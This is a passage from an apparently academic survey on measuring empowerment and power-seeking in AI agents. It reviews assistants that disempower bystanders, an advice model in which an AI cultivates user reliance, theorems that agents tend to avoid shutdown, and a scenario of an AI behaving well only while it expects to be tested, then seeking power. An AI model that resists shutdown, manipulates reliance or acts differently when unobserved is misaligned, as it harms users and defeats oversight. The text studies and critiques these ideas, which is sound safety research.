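Suppose a person meets a robot in a narrow corridor. The robot steps to one side at random, and the person can then walk past on the other side or stay put. If the person had to choose a side before the robot moved, they would get past half the time, which gives 0.322 bits of open-loop empowerment over whether they get past, compared with 1 bit if they can watch the robot first.

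The robot may also respond to the person. If it waits to see which side the person chooses and then moves out of the way, the person has 1 bit of empowerment even with a fixed plan. If it blocks the chosen side instead, the person has 0 bits. A calculation that treats the robot as moving at random gives 0.322 bits in both cases, so it can't distinguish a robot that yields from one that obstructs. Measuring power between agents therefore requires feedback in both the person's choices and the model of the AI.

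### Human empowerment as an objective

Most work on human empowerment tries to build helpful machines rather than to detect dangerous ones. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, wanted a substitute for Asimov's fictional rules that robots must protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Robots can't easily apply a word like "harm". Salge and Polani suggested using the person's empowerment for protection, the channel capacity from the person's actions to the robot's later sensor readings for obedience, and the robot's own empowerment for self-preservation.

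They offered these as secondary guidelines for a robot with a job to do, not as a complete ethics. The obedience measure has the same problem as the buttons with swapped labels, because a robot that reliably did the opposite of every order would score as well as an obedient one. Their definition is also open-loop.

Du and colleagues, whose helper moved blocks away from a trapped person, replaced the capacity with a measure that takes less computation. They simulated the person moving at random and measured the variance of the final states. This made it practical to test the idea with real users, but variance measures how spread out the final states are, not how many the person can choose from. Two equally likely places 10 metres apart have a variance of 25 square metres, while eleven equally likely places spaced evenly over the same 10 metres have a variance of only 10. The capacity is 1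 bit in the first case and 3.46 bits in the second.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead uses effective empowerment, which is a sum over time that discounts later moments. Each term is the information that the person's current action carries about the state at a random later time, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. An assistant can learn to estimate this sum from records of behaviour, so the method works in larger worlds, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. But a person whose next action is always predictable from the state scores zero, like the thermostat.

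In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to programming assistants, which often write a long block of code that includes a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. They train an assistant to write only the predictable part and then stop. The training examples come from existing human-written programs. A language model estimates the probability of the text that follows a random point in a program, and the assistant learns to produce the longest stretch from that point whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant writes the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

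Participants in an 18-person study preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. When a language model simulated the programmer, the success rate on hard problems was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with a conventionally fine-tuned one.

This is good evidence that an assistant should stop when it reaches a real decision. It is weaker evidence that people gained power, because the method estimates how predictable text is and the study measured what users liked. *Who's in Charge?* warns that assistants optimised for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's empowerment in the long run.

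### The bystander

All of these assistants help one person at a time. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a second person whom the assistant isn't trying to help. In its grid worlds, a *user* starts boxed into a corner while a *bystander* also tries to reach a goal. The two don't compete, because they can stand on the same goal square and neither one's reward depends on the other's. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal and learns to increase the user's empowerment.

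In the first world, the assistant could push and pull boxes next to it. It pushed a box into a hallway, which freed the user and trapped the bystander, and it never pulled the box back. Stepping aside would have helped the user as much. An assistant that could only push helped the user less but hurt the bystander about as much. One that could move any box without being on the grid also disempowered the bystander. In the last world, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so more often as training went on. Its objective did not include the bystander. The same thing happened with Du and colleagues' variance and with two measures of how many places the user could reach.

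Yang and colleagues first made 110 variations of one layout by moving the goals and keys, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. But the walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same, and the assistant couldn't see the goals, so the 106 losses are closer to one result repeated many times than to 106 separate results.

A later version of the paper, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, generates the layouts at random. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27–56% of environments, meaning that the bystander ended up with less empowerment than they would have had with an assistant that acts at random. Including the paper's other training objective widens the range to 27–96%. The generator is designed to make the problem possible. It finds a place where the user can be trapped, surrounds the user with boxes and keeps the other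 boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The results therefore show that the harm doesn't depend on one particular hallway, but they don't measure how common it would be in a hospital.

Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment by trying each first step a person could take, letting everyone, including the assistant, move at random afterwards, and measuring how much information the first step provides about where that person ends up. The estimate therefore doesn't measure human empowerment under the assistant's actual policy. They call it a lower bound on effective empowerment, but that can't be right in general, because someone who follows a fixed route has zero effective empowerment and may still get a positive estimate. But the bystanders also lost reward in the example worlds, so the harm isn't just a product of the estimate.

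One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell. Yang and colleagues present this trade-off as a drawback, though they add that it depends on whose interests the assistant should serve. A hospital, for example, might reasonably accept a robot that helps the nurse more slowly if it doesn't block patients from using the door.

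### Adding up power across people and time

A sum treats a bit as equally important whoever has it. If the user goes from 1 bit to 6 while the bystander goes from 3 to 0, the total rises from 4 to 6. Heitzig and Potham designed an objective that would reject this trade. They start from each person's individual power I, which depends on the chances of attaining many possible goals, and combine the values as

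P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and the positive number ξ (xi) sets how much inequality matters. A person's term is large when they have little power and shrinks almost to zero as their power becomes enormous. With ξ = 1, the trade above lowers P from 0.68 to −0.02.

They prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking another person's last bit. This protection is weak when ξ is small. With ξ = 1, a gain to one other person can never justify the loss, but gains to two people can if each ends up with more than 2 bits. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to everyone else on Earth would take a ξ of about 33, and the AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful people.

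Heitzig and Potham treat time and uncertainty in a similar way. Their long-term objective is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

where the sum runs over future times t, γ discounts later ones, and the average is over the ways events could turn out. The positive numbers η and ρ make the AI avoid periods of low power and risky gambles with power. For example, take η = ρ = 1 and ignore discounting. Two years with P at 2 then score 1, while a year at 4 followed by a year at 0 scores −0.09. Their axioms would also allow a formula that prefers the uneven years, so the preference for steadiness is a value judgement that they add.

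What would an AI with this objective do? Heitzig and Potham work out several small cases.

- It would sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order or reply 10% of the time and delay costs 1% per step. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice.
- It would make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. In an earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham build this in by modelling people as if they expect the worst action that the AI hasn't ruled out.
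- It would usually leave its pause button working, but would disable a button that destroys it. Destruction would permanently remove the help that gives people some of their power.

An objective that contains only *human* power still gives the AI a reason to protect itself, and that reason grows stronger as more people depend on it. Heitzig and Potham also expect "inadvertent power seeking". An AI that does research and shares everything it finds might discover things that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it informs. An AI might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them coordinate. They suggest that such effects may be acceptable because the effects occur only when human power, as Heitzig and Potham measure it, rises.

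That defence depends heavily on the measure, which calculates what people can attain given the AI's actual policy. As with the shared light, the measure therefore misses unused power: if an AI could take everyone's power away but doesn't, their measured power isn't reduced.

### Power lost through advice

An AI can reduce a person's power without physically blocking them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an AI that can only talk to a person, and the person is always free to ignore it. In the paper's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so the person stops checking, and a year later can't find the way alone.

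In the model, a fraction ε of the person's behaviour follows the advice, and the rest is what they would have done anyway. Each message can increase this reliance:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message encourages reliance (unrelated to the η in the previous formula), and δ is how fast reliance fades. The AI earns approval from the user. In each round, it can either give the most helpful answer or "cultivate", which makes the answer slightly worse but the user more reliant. By assumption, reliant users give higher ratings.

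Cultivating therefore gives up some approval now for more later. In Oberman's worked example, it lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round and adds 0.01 to reliance, which raises approval by up to 0.01 in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and the AI discounts each round by 5%. If the AI cultivates in the first round, the discounted later gains add up to 0.097 over a 15-round session, which is less than the 0.1 it gave up, and to 0.102 over a 16-round session, which is more.

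The harm is tiny at the 16-round switch, where the AI cultivates once and reliance reaches 1%. If the relationship has no end, the same AI cultivates for 64 rounds and stops when reliance is about 47%. The exact numbers depend on Oberman's choice of parameters. More generally, the same AI with the same reward can be harmless in short sessions and manipulative in long ones, so testing it only in short sessions could miss the problem.

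Whether empowerment detects the loss depends on how the calculation treats the person's reliance on the AI. In the example, the person chooses between a hard task they value and an easy alternative, and the AI's advice always favours the easy one. Both options remain open throughout. If the calculation lets the person follow any policy, including ignoring the advice, their empowerment is 1 bit at both the start and the end. If it treats reliance as part of the environment, someone who intends to do the hard task succeeds only 53% of the time, and empowerment falls to 0.34 bits. The right figure depends on whether the person could stop deferring if they tried, which can't be determined from the formula for capacity.

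Oberman measures the person's power by value rather than in bits. For every possible set of preferences, the measure takes the value the person can *guarantee* whatever the AI says. If the AI can recommend anything the person might do, relying on it more can never raise this guaranteed value. The measure accounts for the risk that an obedient AI will stop obeying, but it also counts reliance on an excellent adviser as a loss of power. Oberman's overall index of disempowerment therefore gives credit for help the person actually receives.

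Oberman's model leaves out what people can learn from advice. Someone told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, but a person in the model either complies or acts as if they had heard nothing. The model therefore can't represent how learning from advice could increase people's power.

Oberman's results about safeguards are still useful. Checking at launch that no single message can do much harm gives little protection, because the harm each message can do is limited by the current level of reliance, which later messages raise. A permanent cap on reliance limits the loss of the guarantee. In the worked example, a cap of 10% limits it to 10%, although the general bound is informative only for caps below 5% at that discount rate. Wiping the AI's memory every 15 rounds would remove the incentive to cultivate reliance, but also the continuity that makes an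 assistant useful. Neither measure would undo harm already done or restore the driver's ability to find the way home.

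## From power held to power sought

People can give an AI system a great deal of power without the system having done anything to get it. Showing that it *seeks* power requires a claim about its behaviour. The argument that empowerment can support such a claim has four premises:

1. Power is the ability to bring about a range of outcomes.
2. Channel capacity measures that ability.
3. An agent seeks power if its behaviour raises its capacity more than a suitable baseline does.
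4. This tendency is the one that people worry about in AI safety.

The first premise captures one ordinary meaning of "power", although it leaves out power over other people. The second works best when one state offers every option that another does, and badly when the options differ in how much they matter. Both concern only power held, so even if we grant them, the step to power sought depends on the other two premises.

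### More power than what?

Premise 3 can be written as a formula. Let π be the agent's policy, β the baseline policy and E(Sₜ) the empowerment of the state after step t. The agent's *excess empowerment* over T steps is

X = average of E(S₁), …, E(S_T) expected under π − the same average expected under β

Both policies start from the same state. Subtracting the baseline removes power the agent would have gained anyway. For example, if a manager gives a robot a master key on Friday regardless of what the robot does, the averages for both policies rise.

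Summing scores over the states a policy visits extends the measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare scores at one fixed state, and note that summing them this way can change a policy's rating.

Choosing β is the hard part. Suppose a robot starts each trip in a hall and returns there afterwards. On each trip, it can stay in the hall or visit one of three unlocked rooms. A key on a hook opens 12 more rooms, but taking the key or putting it back uses up a trip. If we look one trip ahead and record only where the robot goes, it has 2 bits of empowerment without the key (four places) and 4 bits with it (16 places).

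The robot has ten trips in which to deliver a parcel to a locked room. A *tidy* robot takes the key, delivers the parcel, puts the key back and then stays in the hall, which gives it an average of 2.4 bits. A *grasping* robot does the same but keeps the key, so it averages 4 bits. Three baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Baseline's average (bits) | Excess of the tidy robot | Excess of the grasping robot |
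|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | +0.4 | +2 |
| Choose every action at random | 3.13 | −0.73 | +0.87 |
| Deliver the parcel with as little empowerment as possible | 2.4 | 0 | +1.6 |

The tidy robot seeks power according to the first baseline, avoids it according to the second and does neither according to the third.

Inaction is a harsh baseline because it counts any power that the job requires as power sought. Random action isn't a neutral baseline, because the power it gives depends on the environment. Here it gives the robot a lot of power, since a random robot soon takes the key and then, with many other actions available, puts it back only one time in 17. In a building with an open lift shaft, a random robot would soon fall down it, and almost any competent robot would look like a power-seeker by comparison.

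The third baseline comes closest to what we usually mean by power-seeking, which is taking more power than the job needs, but it also goes wrong easily. If we add an off switch that permanently reduces the robot's empowerment to zero, the least empowering way to deliver the parcel is to switch off straight afterwards, which averages 0.8 bits. The tidy robot's excess then rises from 0 to 1.6 bits just because it stays on. An evaluator could fix this by making "be ready for the next parcel" part of the task, but then the verdict depends on how the evaluator describes the task.

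Excess empowerment also depends on the horizon. Over a horizon of two trips, a robot without the key can fetch it and then visit any room, so it already has 4 bits. Every policy in the table, including the grasping robot's, then has an excess of zero. This makes some sense, since someone who can pick up a key at any time has most of the power that the key gives. With a longer horizon, excess empowerment detects only gains and losses that the agent can't quickly reverse, such as copying the key before someone locks it away. Those gains and losses probably matter most.

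### Why realised influence can't replace the formula

Realised influence, the directed information from what the agent actually does to what happens next, can be measured without a baseline, but it gives the wrong answer for a determined agent with a single goal.

A robot could take one key each night, in a fixed order, until it has the keys to all 100 rooms of an office and nobody else can get in. Its realised influence would be zero because, like the thermostat, it is entirely predictable to an observer who knows its rule. A second robot that tosses a coin each night to decide whether to leave a desk lamp on would have a realised influence of 1 bit per night.

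The same problem arises with the grasping robot. Because it follows a fixed routine, its realised influence is zero throughout, yet its excess empowerment over the third baseline is 1.6 bits. Capacity is only an upper limit on realised influence, so it can rise while realised influence stays the same.

Treating the goal as unknown doesn't help much. If the observer thinks the robot has one of two goals, and the robot follows a fixed rule for each, its realised influence over the whole run is at most 1 bit. That limit is the same whether the two goals are to dust different shelves or to take over different cities.

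### Power as a means and power for its own sake

Excess empowerment doesn't show why the grasping robot keeps the key. The robot may expect more parcels for locked rooms, in which case it seeks power *instrumentally*, because the key is useful for its goal. Or its designers may have trained it to maximise empowerment, in which case it seeks power *intrinsically*, and seeks options whether or not it will ever use them.

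We could try to separate the two by making the key useless for deliveries. We could tell both robots that there will be no more parcels for the locked rooms, and offer a small reward for returning the key. If the robots believe this, the instrumental seeker should return the key and the intrinsic seeker may not. The test is harder with an agent whose goals we don't know, because we can't be sure that we have removed every use it has for the key.

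Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideally intelligent agent would seek power for both reasons. Their ideal is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment, weights each by how well it fits experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A variant called Self-AIXI avoids some of the planning by learning to predict its own actions.

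*Variational empowerment* is an estimate of empowerment that uses a learned guess in place of a probability that is too hard to calculate. Hayashi and Takahashi derive

variational empowerment = empowerment − the gap between π\* and ζ

where π\* is the optimal policy, ζ is the agent's current prediction of its own behaviour, and the gap is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π\* and the gap goes to zero. They conclude that an agent that learns to behave optimally also comes to maximise empowerment.

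The conclusion doesn't follow. Shrinking the gap between estimated and actual empowerment makes the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't move the agent anywhere with more empowerment. Suppose an agent is stuck in a room where its empowerment is 1 bit. As it learns, its estimate may rise from 0.6 bits to 1, but its actual empowerment stays at 1 bit.

The derivation also uses the same symbol for two different action distributions. Empowerment requires the distribution that carries the most information, but the derivation calculates the gap with the optimal policy's distribution. Information sent under the optimal policy is realised influence, which is zero if that policy is deterministic. Hayashi and Takahashi also say that the weight on the empowerment term can be reduced over time so that external reward eventually dominates. Such an agent might still seek power in the long run, but it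 would do so for the sake of reward.

Power-seeking can be intrinsic, as it is in any agent trained to maximise empowerment. But if most systems aren't trained that way, the more important question is how often other goals lead to power-seeking.

### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing an action with an alternative, which serves as the baseline. One action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has, on average, at least as much POWER as the state the other leads to. POWER is how well an optimal agent does over many possible reward functions.

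Their main argument is about a fork where the larger branch contains a copy of everything in the smaller one. They swap the rewards of corresponding states, as in their comparison of two states' POWER, to show that for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor the larger branch as favor the smaller one. Under further conditions on the fork, the larger branch also has at least as much POWER for most rearrangements, so the same action tends to be both optimal and POWER-seeking.

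They also prove a more general result for agents that care only about their average reward over an endless future. If such an agent could settle in any of several states, then for any given one of them, settling elsewhere is optimal under most rearrangements of its rewards. An agent that is shut down stays in that state forever, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, it is usually optimal not to run into the nearest ghost, even though most of the reward functions considered are unrelated to the game's score.

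These theorems assume an optimal agent, a finite world that it can observe completely, and exact symmetries between the branches. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are often only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

The result isn't true by definition, because seeking POWER can be a detour. In one of the paper's examples, the first path keeps three final outcomes open and the second keeps only two of them. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 3/4 on the first path and 2/3 on the second. But the second path is optimal two times in three, because that is how often the best outcome is one of the two it keeps, and an agent that knows its rewards then has no use for the third.

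*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from outcome set A to outcome set B if every setting that leads to A can be rearranged in n ways that lead to B instead, and all the rearranged settings are different. Then at least n times as many rearrangements of a setting lead to B as to A.

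Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a cherry, with an apple or dead, and the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders and a fruit has it in the other four, so n is 2. The argument doesn't require the procedure to pick the best outcome. It also covers a procedure that ignores its settings and chooses an outcome at random, since that survives two times in three, but not one that always chooses death.

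Retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple. The early algorithm DQN couldn't train an agent to leave the first room under any of the item rewards they considered, so changing those rewards couldn't redirect the agent to other rooms. A better algorithm might train an agent to reach a few more rooms. If a reward for a key keeps that agent in the first room, moving the reward to a sword in one of the other rooms will lead the agent to leave and get it. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and speculate that such methods will, for most reward settings, eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world.

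The prediction depends on whether training can redirect the choice of moves or the choice of final outcomes. Suppose the player dies unless its first move is down the ladder. There are five possible first moves, so a procedure that can be redirected among moves will usually choose one of the four fatal ones. A procedure that can be redirected among final outcomes will usually survive, because nearly all the outcomes lie beyond the ladder.

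Neither paper models which goals training is likely to produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent that always found the coin at the end of the level may have learned the goal of getting the coin or the goal of reaching the end. Both goals fit its training, and they lead to different behaviour only when the coin is moved.

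Suppose a trained agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and some goal that fits its training makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a new goal. Under this goal the agent carries on, because it can repeatedly collect the reward it would have collected only once by shutting down. If there are n suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine states, that is at least 90%.

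A state is suitable if the agent's visits to it, discounted for delay, add up to more than one. If the agent needs three steps to get there and can then stay forever, the state is suitable when the discount rate γ is above 0.618. More states qualify as the agent becomes more patient, so the percentage rises.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, chosen at random from those that fit its training. They also assume that the world is finite, rewards are never negative, the agent is patient, and it can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The condition on rewards matters because an agent that expected only losses would have a good reason to shut down.

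The proof seems to need one more assumption. It allows rewards in unvisited states to be moved around because this doesn't change the rewards the agent received in training. But suppose the agent always turned left in training, and turning right would have led to an unvisited state. If we move a huge reward there, turning left is no longer optimal, so the new goal doesn't fit the agent's behavior in training. The argument works if the agent couldn't have reached the relevant new states from its training states. That might be true of a system moved from a simulation to a factory, but not of one that could have opened a certain door in training and never did.

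### From counting goals to predicting agents

Thorstad objects that facts about rearranged goals reveal little about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit a crime.

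This seems right about the percentages. Krakovna and Kramar's 90% is a share of the goals on a list, not of trained agents, and training may make some of those goals far more likely than others. They partly answer this by considering only goals that fit the training, which rules out many of the absurd rearrangements. The theorem still supports a more modest and useful warning that, under its assumptions, good behaviour in training doesn't rule out avoiding shutdown later.

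Thorstad's other main objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states. The agent counts sheep in every one of them and can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the counting argument predicts that most agents will go there and stay. Either this is an easy solution to the problem of shutdown, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In the second case, it is unclear why the number of states should matter at all.

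Dreamland resembles the board of useless switches, which has more empowerment than the doors people want to use. A count of goals and a count of bits both depend on which differences between states we include. Defenders of the theorems can reasonably reply that real goals usually concern the world outside Dreamland, but that reply uses information about what agents want, which the counting argument was supposed to work without.

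Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for what can be predicted about an agent when we know almost nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and that its utilities come from some distribution that doesn't favour one outcome over another, rules out no set of preferences, and practically never gives an agent that is indifferent to everything. He describes a position by its *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. The strength of the prediction depends on how two positions compare:

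| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses between the two |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other offers, and some more | It is more likely to choose the more powerful one |
| Every lottery that the other offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | It is practically certain to choose the more powerful one |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and some more | It is at least as likely to choose the more powerful one |
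| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | It is more likely to choose the more powerful one |

Tarsney argues that survival, information and money usually improve an agent's position in one of the first two ways. An agent that survives can generally still choose to do nothing, and one that learns something can ignore it.

But many pairs of positions don't fit any row of the table, and Tarsney proves that every complete ranking gets some choices wrong for some distribution of goals. This applies to empowerment, since it assigns each position a number of bits and so ranks every position against every other.

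His proof uses a choice between two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. A *veto* lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A *boost* lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. Some agents are easy to please and value every outcome at 1 except one, which they value at 0. Others are hard to please and value only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0.

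| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Value to an agent that is easy to please | 1 | 0.917 |
| Value to an agent that is hard to please | 0.111 | 0.25 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.152 | 0.133 |
| POWER, with independent uniform rewards | 0.545 | 0.568 |

Empowerment ranks the veto above the boost, but POWER reverses the order. A hard-to-please agent that takes the boost more than doubles its chance of getting what it wants, yet its excess empowerment compared with taking the veto is negative. Under Premise 3, the agent would therefore count as giving up power.

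*Absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an important exception because it is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so disagreements about vetoes and boosts would hardly matter if an AI system had a good chance of getting it. Tarsney thinks the prediction would be much weaker in a crowded world where nobody could hope for that much power and trying to get it was risky.

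### Do all long-term goals lead to power?

Some people go much further and argue that the more patient an agent is, the less its best plan depends on what it wants. They conclude that all perfectly patient agents would have the same plan, which is to take control of everything. Empowerment would then be a good stand-in for any long-term goal. They welcome this because an AI system could look after people's long-term interests by increasing their empowerment, without first learning their values.

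Whether an agent should gather resources before pursuing its goal can depend on its discount factor, γ. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of reaching its goal now, or 95% if it first spends ten steps gathering resources. With γ = 0.9, waiting reduces the value of the goal by about 65%, so the agent should pursue it immediately. With γ = 0.99, waiting reduces it by less than 10%, so the agent should gather resources first.

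A patient agent loses little by taking a detour, but patience doesn't make the detour useful. If the agent can already reach its goal with certainty, it gains nothing from more resources, however patient it is. A very patient agent whose favourite place is a dead end should go there and stay, even though it will have no empowerment there. Patience also has no bearing on the choice between the veto and the boost.

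Critics also point out that people often want to give up options, as when a tourist gets into a submarine or a protester chains herself to a tree. Du and colleagues tested an assistant for pilots of a simulated lunar lander. When they gave too much weight to empowerment, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, because landing leaves fewer options.

Defenders reply that the landing game is too short, and that landing safely would be the empowering choice if the craft could run out of fuel and the crew had years of work to do on the surface. They would have an assistant use empowerment only for the long term and learn people's short-term wishes directly. This division is sensible, but someone has to decide where the long term begins. An assistant that looks too far ahead might never let anyone spend their savings. It might also do well by its own standard if it persuaded people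 to care more about power.

The debate suggests a way to tell the two kinds of power-seeking apart. An agent with a long-term goal and an agent that wants only empowerment may behave identically while they accumulate resources. They should differ when it is time to use those resources, because the agent with a goal will give up options to achieve it, while the other will keep its options open.

### Is this the tendency to worry about?

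Even with a good baseline, an agent can have positive excess empowerment without seeking power in the way that matters for safety, and vice versa. This is contrary to Premise 4, which equates the two.

Some power-seeking is harmless or even welcome. Turner and Tadepalli describe a robot mapmaker that prevents its own deactivation, which its owners may well want if that means avoiding a puddle. One agent can also gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would go along with whatever any of them suggested. In his sense of power, each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

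Excess empowerment is evidence that an agent pursues some power, but it isn't clear how many bits would be evidence that it pursues enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is Thorstad's further step. The grasping robot's 1.6 bits amount to about three times as many options. An agent that went from controlling one power station to controlling three would gain the same amount.

An agent can also cause the harms people fear without raising its own capacity. It might cut off electricity to a million homes and have fewer options afterwards. It might weaken everyone else while its own position stays the same. Or it might set up a copy of itself that pursues the same goal but takes no orders, and the copy's power wouldn't appear in the original's score. Comparing the AI's excess empowerment with the change in other people's empowerment would detect the second case, but not necessarily the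 others.

Finally, a tendency includes what an agent would do in situations it hasn't yet met. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an AI system with the wrong goals would behave as people want only while it expected its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, as it usually would in training. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. Such a system could have an excess empowerment of zero in every test it recognised as a test. The average in the formula covers only the states the agent visits, so it can reveal this tendency only if some of those states give the agent a chance to gain power and a reason to think nobody will stop it.

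## Estimating empowerment in trained agents

To calculate an agent's excess empowerment, an evaluator needs the empowerment of every state the agent visits. All the calculations so far started from known probabilities, such as the one-half chance that a search drains the soda-can robot's battery. Nobody knows those probabilities for a language model browsing the web, so the evaluator has only records of what the agent did and what happened next.

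Researchers use four main kinds of estimate, which differ in what they estimate as well as in how accurate they are:

| Method | What it estimates | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned decoder | Open-loop capacity | Too low in theory |
| Contrastive | Realised influence of the behaviour in the records | Too low, and never above log₂ K with K samples |
| Linear-Gaussian | Open-loop capacity for small actions | Either way |
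| Learned skills | Closed-loop capacity | Too low in theory |

### Guessing the actions from the result

If an agent has a lot of influence, someone who sees the final state should be able to guess what the agent did. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an estimate. They train a neural network, the *decoder*, to guess the agent's action sequence A from the starting state s and the final state S′. If q is the probability that the decoder gives to the sequence and p is the true probability, then

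I(A ; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

= H(A | s) + E[log₂ p(A | S′, s)]

≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | S′, s)]

The last line holds because it differs from the line above by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The result is called a *variational lower bound*. We can use it without knowing the world's probabilities, because the average in the bound can be estimated from recorded runs.

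In the noisy switch example, the light follows the switch nine times in ten. If the agent sets the switch at random, a decoder that sees the light and assigns 90% to the matching position gives the true probabilities, and the bound is 0.531 bits. The bound falls to 0.323 bits for an overconfident decoder that assigns 99%, and to zero for one that always assigns 50%.

Computing capacity also requires finding the best distribution over action sequences. Mohamed and Rezende therefore alternate between improving the decoder and raising the probability of the sequences it can identify. They limit the entropy of the sequences because the variance can otherwise grow without bound in some continuous worlds. The agent fixes each sequence in advance, so the method estimates open-loop capacity. An imperfect decoder and an imperfect choice of sequences both make the estimate too low.

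In practice the estimate can also be too high. Suppose the switch isn't connected to anything, and a large decoder memorises which switch position went with each of a hundred slightly different photographs of the light. On those photographs, the formula gives 1 bit of influence. On new photographs, the decoder would do no better than chance and the formula would give zero or less, so an evaluator should test the decoder on records it wasn't trained on. Mohamed and Rezende take their final number from another network, which they train to approximate the bound quickly, and that network's errors can make the number too high or too low.

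### Picking the real future out of a line-up

Guessing a long action sequence is hard, especially when each action is a paragraph of text. A *contrastive* estimate replaces it with a multiple-choice question. A network receives the current state, the action and K possible futures. One of them is what really followed, and the others come from elsewhere in the records. The network gives each future a score f, and the estimate, known as InfoNCE, is the average of

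log₂ [ e^f(real future) / mean of e^f over all K futures ]

The real future is one of the K, so the mean is at least 1/K of the numerator and the fraction can't exceed K. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) points out that the estimate therefore can't exceed log K, however large the true information is. With 256 futures, the maximum estimate is 8 bits. In the maze where a scribe records every action, empowerment is 23.2 bits, so K would have to be nearly 10 million for the estimate to reach the true value.

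The estimate can be too low even when the ceiling is high enough. If an agent chooses freely among eight outcomes, the true value is 3 bits. With eight futures per question, even perfect scoring gives only 2.25 bits on average, because some of the alternatives happen to match the real future. With 256 futures, the average is 2.98 bits.

These results require independent alternatives. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that if the alternatives depend on one another, the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. This matters for agents because pages from one browsing session have far more in common than pages from different sessions.

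A contrastive estimate by itself measures realised influence, because it doesn't search for the best actions. To estimate capacity, a researcher would also have to vary the agent's behaviour and look for the behaviour that scores highest.

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) compares several estimators and shows how much the choice can matter. A skill-based method reached its log K ceiling in almost every state, so its scores can't be used to find powerful positions. Another method was "virtually unbounded" because its estimates varied so much. A contrastive method did better, but its estimates were noisy and captured only the broad pattern.

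### Assuming that the world is simple nearby

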